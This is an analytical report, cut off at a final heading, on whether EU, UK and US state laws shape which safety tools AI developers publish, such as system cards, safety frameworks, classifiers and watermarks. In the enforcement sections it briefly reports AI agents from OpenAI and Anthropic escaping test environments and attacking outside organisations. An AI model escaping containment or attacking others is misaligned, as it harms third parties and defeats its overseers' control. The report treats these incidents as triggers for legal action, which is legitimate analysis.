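# Whether regulation shapes which AI safety tools developers release

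## The safety tools and the laws in question

Companies that train and release AI models also release tools meant to make those models safer or to let outsiders judge how safe they are. These include documents, such as reports of test results and policies for handling severe risks, and software, such as filters that catch dangerous requests and hidden marks that identify a picture as AI-generated. Companies released many of these tools before any law dealt with them. Since 2022, the European Union, the United Kingdom and some American states have passed laws that require some of the tools, encourage others and do not address the rest. It is unclear how far those laws explain what companies release, and whether the releases make AI safer or mainly document compliance.

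Meta released Llama Guard on 7 December 2023, when no law required it to. Llama Guard is a language model of about seven billion parameters that labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm if it is unsafe. Meta published the model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act within two days of the release, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. By then Meta had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for meeting those duties.

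The release date rules out the simplest explanation for this tool, that the company released it in response to a duty already in law. Law may still have influenced the release, since legislation was plainly on its way and a company may release a tool to get ahead of a law or to soften one.

### The tools and documents

A company that trains and releases an AI model is called a developer, or a provider in EU law. The document developers publish most often is the system card (some call it a model card), a public report released with a model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. A typical system card gives results from tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, describes how outside experts tried to break the safeguards, and explains why the company thought release acceptable. A safety framework is a developer's standing public policy on how it tests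 for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It usually sets capability thresholds and the protections the company will add before releasing a model that reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. If both documents are public and specific enough, readers can compare a system card with the framework to check whether the company did what it promised.

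A safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, is a model that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed under a policy. A developer can run it on users' messages, the main model's replies, or both. The classifier returns a label or a score, and other software blocks the message, logs it or passes it to a person. Whoever runs it must choose the score that triggers a block. A lower threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones, so the same classifier can be strict in one product and lax in another.

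"Moderation tool" is a broader term than "classifier" and covers anything a platform uses to apply its content rules at scale, including classifiers, digital fingerprints of known illegal images, queues for human reviewers and appeals systems. Since 2022, OpenAI has offered a free moderation service to users of its API. Users send in text and receive scores for categories such as violence or self-harm, but they don't receive a copy of the classifier.

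A watermark is a pattern that a system adds to its output and that software can detect but people do not notice. In an image, it may be small changes to pixel values. In text, it may be a slight statistical preference for certain words, too weak to see in a sentence but measurable over a few paragraphs. Developers also attach metadata, a record of origin stored alongside the content, which is easy to read and remove. A detector is a program that looks for such marks, and if only the developer has it, no one else can tell the developer's output from other content.

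### Public release, confidential filing and in-house use

A developer that builds a safety classifier can run it inside its own product without sharing it (in-house use), describe it to a regulator in a document that nobody else sees (confidential filing), or make it available to everyone (public release). The developer has the same choices with documents such as test results, which it can keep to itself, send to an authority, or publish in a system card.

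A law can compel any one of these without the others, and most arguments about whether regulation "works" on safety tools confuse them. Someone who counts downloads and web pages will miss the effect of a law that requires developers to file documents with a regulator. The amount a developer publishes on its website is also an unreliable guide to how strong its filters are.

EU law requires developers to give certain information to firms that build products on their models. This information reaches more people than a filing does, but it is not public, and confidentiality terms can cover it.

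### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it and moved several dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Its best-known change postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam marking as examples of high-risk uses. The delay matters to firms that sell those systems, but the duties that most directly affect system cards, frameworks and watermarks remain in place because they are in other articles.

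Article 53 covers every developer of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many kinds of task and that others can build into products. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold at 10^23 arithmetic operations of training. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four duties:

- The developer must write technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The AI Office is the Commission's AI regulator.
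- It must give firms that want to integrate the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Only the fourth duty requires public release. Evaluation results, the item on this list closest to a system card, fall under the first duty, and the article applies confidentiality rules to whatever authorities obtain. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

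*Article 55* adds duties for the most capable models to address systemic risk. CSET puts the current threshold at 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general threshold, and counts GPT-4 among the models above it. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The article does not require developers to publish any of this, and it repeats the confidentiality clause.

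Both articles have applied since 2 August 2025. Under *Article 111*, developers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period complicates research on the Act's effects, because a missing document for an older model may be lawful.

Article 50, on *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, covers what AI systems produce and how they interact with people more than how they are tested. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make the content detectable as artificial. The Act expects these methods to work reliably, hold up against interference and be compatible with other systems, but only within the limits of current technology and with some allowance for cost. Anyone who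 uses an AI system professionally to make a deep fake must disclose it, though the rules are lighter for plainly artistic or satirical work.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes source code, very short strings of text, and output that passes only between machines from the marking duty. The Commission also points developers to a voluntary code on marking and detection, separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The duty is therefore only days old for the large image generators and chatbots that were already in use. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, expect visible reactions from August 2026, since the Commission also gained the power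 to fine developers under Article 53 on 2 August.

The Omnibus added a ban that bears more directly on safety classifiers than anything in the original Act. Since 2 December 2026, developers may not market AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant modification and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, restricting usage, and classifying and filtering content. An image generator without an effective barrier is therefore unlawful in the EU, but the developer can choose which barrier to use and has no duty to share it.

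### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and terms such as "assess and mitigate" leave much open to interpretation. To clarify them, the EU produced the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

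Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a signatory met the Act. This contradicts CSET, which wrote when the Code appeared that adherence would bring that presumption. Articles 53 and 55 reserve it for harmonised European standards. Until those standards exist, a signatory gets an accepted method of showing compliance and a lighter administrative load, while a developer that does not sign has to persuade the Commission another way.

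The transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), implements Article 53 mainly through the Model Documentation Form, a template for the information that a developer must hold about each model. Signatories send the AI Office the parts it requests. They give integrators the parts intended for them and answer further requests within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. They keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter guarantees the public only a contact address, which is meant for the AI Office and integrators. It encourages signatories "to consider" whether they can disclose the other information publicly.

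The safety and security chapter requires much more work. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, built it around two documents that resemble the safety framework and the system card but are written for a different reader.

The first is the Safety and Security Framework. In it, the developer must set measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, and describe the protections needed at each tier. The developer must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier that its existing models have reached, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any say in decisions to proceed. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After that, it must assess the framework at least every 12 months, including any failures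 to follow it and the reasons for them. CSET lists four risks that the framework must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

The second document, the Model Report, covers a single model. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. It must supply all evaluation results that bear on those risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of input and output from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see the model's raw behaviour as well as its scores. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and attach any reports from outside evaluators. The developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith may send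 an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Few published system cards go this far, and the public has no right to see a Model Report. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as no riskier than a suitable reference model. CSET thought the chapter stricter than industry practice on nearly everything else, but criticised it on this point because outsiders cannot scrutinise procedures they cannot see. That criticism seems right. A developer may deliver its Model Report through a publicly accessible link, so one document can in principle serve as both the regulatory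 filing and the system card. However, the regulator's copy may not be redacted, which gives most companies a reason to write two documents.

The chapter also sets deadlines for incident reports. A developer has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

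The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, announcing that "xAI supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, but refusing does not exempt it or any other developer from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so signing may not have been entirely voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets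 no deadline for signing, so developers can still join.

### American state laws

By contrast, California made publication the main duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

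A large developer must write a safety framework, post it on its website and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, tests for them, decides on safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophe is a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, through one of a few routes, such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, the company must publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

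SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than they deploy it. Smaller companies must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law lets developers include the report in a larger document and specifically mentions system cards and model cards. The legislature made compulsory, at least in outline, a practice that leading companies already followed. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why.

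SB 53 also requires developers to report some information confidentially. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

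New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

### Platform laws

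Online platforms had moderation tools long before chatbots existed, and the laws governing those tools predate the AI laws. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, act to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They send the results to the authorities first and later publish versions from which they may remove confidential information.

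Most platforms, including smaller ones, must also publish transparency reports on moderation. These reports describe any automated moderation the platform uses and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The DSA thus makes figures about classifiers public, while the classifiers themselves stay inside the company. Regulators can also require the largest platforms to explain how their algorithmic systems work and how they tested them.

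The DSA and the AI Act overlap when a platform contains an AI system, such as an assistant inside a large social network. Under the Omnibus, the system is judged first through the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 follows a similar plan. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and of harm to children, keep records and reduce the risks. The communications regulator, Ofcom, supervises them and can demand transparency reports from the largest services. It can also order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material, which would directly require in-house use.

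| Law | Main duty | Who receives the result | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Mark synthetic output so that software can detect it | Anyone able to read the mark | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Information for integrators | Firms that build on the model | Same |
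| AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | The public | Same |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | Same |
| AI Act, Article 5 as amended | Safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Nobody; in-house use is enough | 2 December 2026 |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety and Security Framework; Model Report | AI Office; public summaries only where necessary | Published 10 July 2025 |
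| SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public; the state | 1 January 2027 |
| DSA | Risk assessments and audits for the largest services | The authorities, then the public in edited form | August 2023 for the first services |
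| DSA | Transparency reports on moderation | The public | February 2024 for most services |
| Online Safety Act | Risk assessments and protective measures | The service's own records; Ofcom | March 2025 for illegal content; July 2025 for children |

### Whether any law requires a published safety classifier

None of the provisions in the table requires a developer to publish a safety classifier. The closest is a line in the Code of Practice, where Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safety measures that a signatory might adopt. These include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and "offering tools for other actors to use" against the model's risks. Releasing an open classifier would fit the second description well. But these are only examples of how to meet a duty to take appropriate measures, and a developer can meet that duty with filters that it keeps on its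 own servers.

The amended ban on intimate images can require developers to include some safeguard before they sell an image generator in the EU. A classifier is one of several options, and the ban adds no requirement to make the safeguard public. SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they approach safeguards, but not to release the safeguards themselves. The DSA requires platforms to publish error rates.

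Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs. Firms that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption could slightly favour an open classifier over a proprietary one, but it does not require a company to build or release one, and the duty will not apply before December 2027.

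Documents and software therefore need separate explanations. California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the open question is how much they would have published anyway. No such duty applies to publishing a classifier, so any legal influence has to be indirect, for instance through customers who need filters to meet their own legal duties.

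## What developers gain and lose by releasing safety tools

A law can lead a company to release more safety tools by requiring it to, by making compliance easier to prove, by setting a deadline, or by placing duties on customers who then need help from their supplier. It can also discourage release by making it riskier or by allowing the company to satisfy a regulator in private. Which effect is stronger depends on the tool, the size of the penalty and how likely an authority is to impose it.

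### Reasons to release more

A direct mandate works best where outsiders can see a breach. Anyone can check whether a large developer has posted the safety framework that SB 53 requires, so journalists and campaign groups do part of the regulator's work for free. But visibility may not be enough to secure compliance. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to publish one document, a summary of their training content. In August 2026, a year after that duty began, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only sketchy information or none. Some of those gaps may be lawful, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. Still, the Commission had no power to fine anyone during that year, so patchy compliance is roughly what one would expect.

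Signing the Code of Practice makes it easier for a company to prove compliance. The Commission says it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the first formal requests did not go to every developer because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. She did not name those developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether signing the Code helped them avoid a request.

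This incentive favours documents written for the AI Office and affects publication indirectly. A company that has already run the tests and written a Model Report can edit it into a system card with little extra work. The Code would then be one reason companies publish some documents that it does not require.

Companies also prepare ahead of deadlines because tests, legal review and executive approval take months, and starting early lets them correct mistakes before regulators can fine them. An early release may also influence the law, since it gives legislators an existing practice to copy. In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the largest models. They instead proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, along with mandatory model cards, which developers were already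 publishing.

If the law affects safety classifiers, it will most likely do so through developers' business customers. A company that uses someone else's model to make deep fakes or write news must meet its own disclosure duties under Article 50. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis that such companies should ask their suppliers how they mark output and whether those suppliers are relying on the grace period that ended on 2 December. The AI Office has also opened a channel for firms that build on a model to complain about its developer's documentation, copyright policy or security.

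Customer demand explains why a developer would make a safety tool available to clients better than it explains why the developer would give the tool to everyone. A developer can meet that demand without a public release, by answering customers' questions under a confidentiality agreement or by selling access to a filter that stays on its own servers. Publishing an answer does take less work when hundreds of customers ask the same question.

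### Reasons to release less

Anything a company publishes about its safeguards can be used against it in a lawsuit. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on the company's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Florida had already brought deceptive-trade, product-liability and negligence claims against the company in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

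A cautious lawyer who read these cases would recommend making fewer and vaguer promises. That would give a company only limited protection, because Bonta also sued for public nuisance, a claim that concerns the danger itself and does not depend on what the company said.

SB 53 adds to this problem because it obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing for its new Astra models, including for loss of control. A less specific framework would have given the group less to check, so although the law rewards companies for having a framework, it also exposes them to more such allegations if the framework is detailed.

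Companies also object that disclosure destroys trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The argument is stronger for training data than for most safety documents, because a competitor gains much more from learning what data a model was trained on than from learning how often it refused to discuss nerve agents. SB 53 also allows companies to redact trade secrets.

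Confidential filing can replace publication, because a company that has given a regulator the full account can tell its critics that the proper authority has seen everything. But a company that publishes a lot may also tell regulators little beyond what is already public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The EU's AI Office met a milder version of this problem. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, states that the office made formal requests after it judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

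Finally, a law may require only what companies already do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the resulting standard to Fortune (2026) as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Most of the documents such a law requires would exist without it. Its main effect would be to stop companies from withdrawing them later because of competition or cost, which is hard to observe because no one can see which documents companies would otherwise have withdrawn.

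### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists have studied a related problem for half a century. Organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect of them, but the work inside carries on much as before. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) observed that many formal structures do little to make an organisation more efficient. Schools, hospitals and firms adopt particular departments, job titles and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Doing so gives them legitimacy, which brings funding, staff and protection from criticism.

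The rules an organisation adopts often conflict with its daily work or with one another. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, which means letting their actual work differ from their formal structure. They keep their goals vague, leave professionals to work unsupervised and avoid inspecting results closely. A school can report exactly how many pupils it has enrolled and certified but evaluate its teaching only loosely. Managers, staff and outsiders sustain the arrangement by assuming that everyone is acting in good faith. Decoupling is not fraud, and the people who write the rules may believe in them completely.

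Decoupling in an AI company would mean that it has a safety framework with careful thresholds, but commercial pressure determines its release schedule. According to the theory, inspecting the activity itself would prevent this.

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman applied these ideas to law by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the rules that followed it. These laws banned discrimination without defining it precisely, dealt more with procedures than with results, and were weakly enforced. Edelman argued that employers tend to respond to such laws by creating visible signs of compliance. Using a survey of 346 organisations, she found that those closest to government tended to set up anti-discrimination offices and written rules earlier. These offices and rules spread as employers and personnel professionals came to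 treat them as the normal way to comply, whether or not they changed who got hired.

Edelman's later work matters more for AI because it shows that regulated organisations help to decide what counts as compliance, which she called the "endogeneity" of law. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) showed that personnel professionals recommended internal grievance procedures as a defence against lawsuits before the courts had clearly accepted them as one. Judges then began to accept them. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could escape liability for some harassment by supervisors if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct it, for instance through a complaints procedure that the employee had unreasonably failed to use. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965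 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

The history of system cards and safety frameworks looks similar so far. Companies invented the formats, and legislators and the drafters of the EU Code then built duties around them. Like the civil rights laws, the AI Act is worded broadly and leaves companies a lot of room to decide how to comply. But the parallel is incomplete, because the Code requires samples of a model's raw output and the AI Office can test models itself. Decoupled organisations avoid this kind of inspection. Edelman also allowed that symbolic structures can become substantive, because the people hired to run them may come to push for real change.

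Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, give a more specific account of how disclosure laws for AI fail. They concentrate on training data and describe three fallacies, each of which corresponds to a gap:

- The specification gap lies between the purpose of a law and the information it requires. Someone who wants to know whether a model's training data included a particular file needs to be able to query the dataset, but current laws require only general descriptions of it.
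- The enforcement gap lies between what a company must disclose and what anyone can verify. A trained model reveals only part of its training data, so an outsider who has the model alone cannot confirm that the developer listed every source.
- The outcome gap lies between disclosure and better conduct. A company can publish an accurate summary and change nothing, and most readers may not understand or use it.

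All three gaps could affect safety documents too. A summary of test results may omit what a reader needs to judge the risk, outsiders may be unable to repeat the tests, and an alarming result may not delay a release. The enforcement gap is smaller for safety tests than for training data, because an evaluator with access to the model can rerun many of the tests.

### What a breach could cost

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is punishable on its own, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them.

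**Illustration (assumed figures).** A developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and faces a 1% chance of the maximum fine under each law. The expected penalty is the probability multiplied by the fine:

- AI Act: 1% × (3% × €20 billion) = 1% × €600 million = €6 million
- SB 53, one violation: 1% × $1 million = $10,000

If a euro and a dollar are treated as roughly equal, California would have to prove about 600 violations to match the expected penalty under the AI Act. No court has yet settled how to count those violations.

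Suppose that publishing full test results would cost this developer €1 million in staff time and lost advantage. An expected fine of €6 million would justify the expense and one of $10,000 would not, but the AI Act does not require the company to publish those results. Its larger fine mostly enforces duties to file confidential documents, while California's smaller fine enforces duties to publish. On fines alone, a company has a strong reason to give the AI Office a thorough report and a weak reason to publish one in California.

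Beyond any fine, a finding that a developer broke a safety law would worry customers and investors and could support private lawsuits. Losing access to the EU market could cost more than any fine. These risks may explain why a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would respond to a $1 million penalty. However, the 1% figure is invented, and regulators rarely begin with the maximum penalty.

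### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's AI Office had 36 people in the unit that evaluates models when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

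Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, singling out those that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. This is the clearest case so far of the EU using its new powers to get a document published.

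In October the office asked about the summer's security incidents, questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a test in which its Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

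Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

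Even a willing regulator has to rely mostly on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their criticism is hard to dismiss when there are 36 evaluators and more than 20 signatories to the Code.

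California has acted more forcefully, but so far mainly under older laws. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither that allegation nor the one about the Astra models has led to an announced case under SB 53.

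The Hugging Face attack produced a quicker response. According to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, when his office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The November lawsuit followed, and its caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Pho had explained in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, called this gap a mistake.

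California's record is discouraging for a company deciding what to publish. Companies have received bad publicity but no known penalty for missing documents, while statements about safety have become evidence in a major lawsuit. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigations, so withholding information after an incident is also risky.

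### How to tell legal pressure from other motives

A company that publishes a safety document may want to obey the law, reassure customers, impress researchers or reduce a danger it believes is real. It can have several of these motives at once, but they predict different patterns of publication.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If law is the cause, releases should cluster shortly before a duty or penalty begins. SB 53 is a fairly clear test because it took effect on a single day, 1 January 2026. August 2026 is much harder to interpret because the EU's enforcement powers began within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and a company that improved its documents that month may have been responding to either or both. Companies also prepare early, so a document published a year before a deadline may still be a response to it. Postponements may be more revealing. When the EU delayed its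 rules for high-risk systems, suppliers could put off their documents if they were working to the deadline, but had no reason to change their plans if they were acting on principle.

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Researchers can compare developers above and below that threshold, before and after January 2026, to help separate the law's effect from industry-wide trends. For example, if the share of larger companies with a published framework rose by 30 percentage points and the share of smaller companies rose by 20, the simplest estimate of the law's effect would be the difference, 10 points. That estimate would be too low if smaller companies copied the larger ones, and too high if larger companies were already improving faster for other reasons. Only a handful of developers exceed the threshold, so one company's decision could change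 the result.

Statutory wording is more direct evidence of a law's influence. A framework that adopted SB 53's numerical definition of a catastrophe after the law passed almost certainly reflects the law, unless the company used those figures earlier and the legislature borrowed them. But new wording proves only that someone edited the document with the statute in mind. Edelman's theory predicts such edits whether or not the company changes how it tests its models.

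Companies also state their reasons, but they adapt them to the audience. They tend to credit their values in public blog posts and stress compliance in letters to regulators. Statements against a company's own interest deserve more weight, such as a warning to investors that a law will delay a product. Internal messages would be better evidence still, and lawsuits sometimes reveal them. If the California case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, those documents may show what OpenAI's staff thought they were doing when they wrote the safety statements that Bonta now calls misleading.

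## How system cards and safety frameworks changed as the laws took effect

Developers published system cards and safety frameworks before any law required either, so any effect of the laws has to be measured against what companies already did. The system card grew out of the model card, a short document that states a model's intended uses and its accuracy for each of several groups of people. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that every trained model come with one. In April 2022 OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, which covered the filters and access rules around the model as well as the model itself. Its card for GPT-4, in March 2023, described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model, and many later cards do the same.

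Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks for severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

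Most of the companies that kept the promise worked to that deadline. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the 12 (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) published their first version between 3 and 17 February 2025, though xAI labelled its version a draft. A voluntary promise with a deadline produced this cluster, but the same cluster would look like strong evidence that a law had worked if a legal duty had begun that month. IBM and Mistral AI also signed in Seoul but are not among Zhu's 12 developers, which suggests that not every signatory kept the promise.

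Companies knew that regulation was coming. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul promise.

### Whether law followed practice

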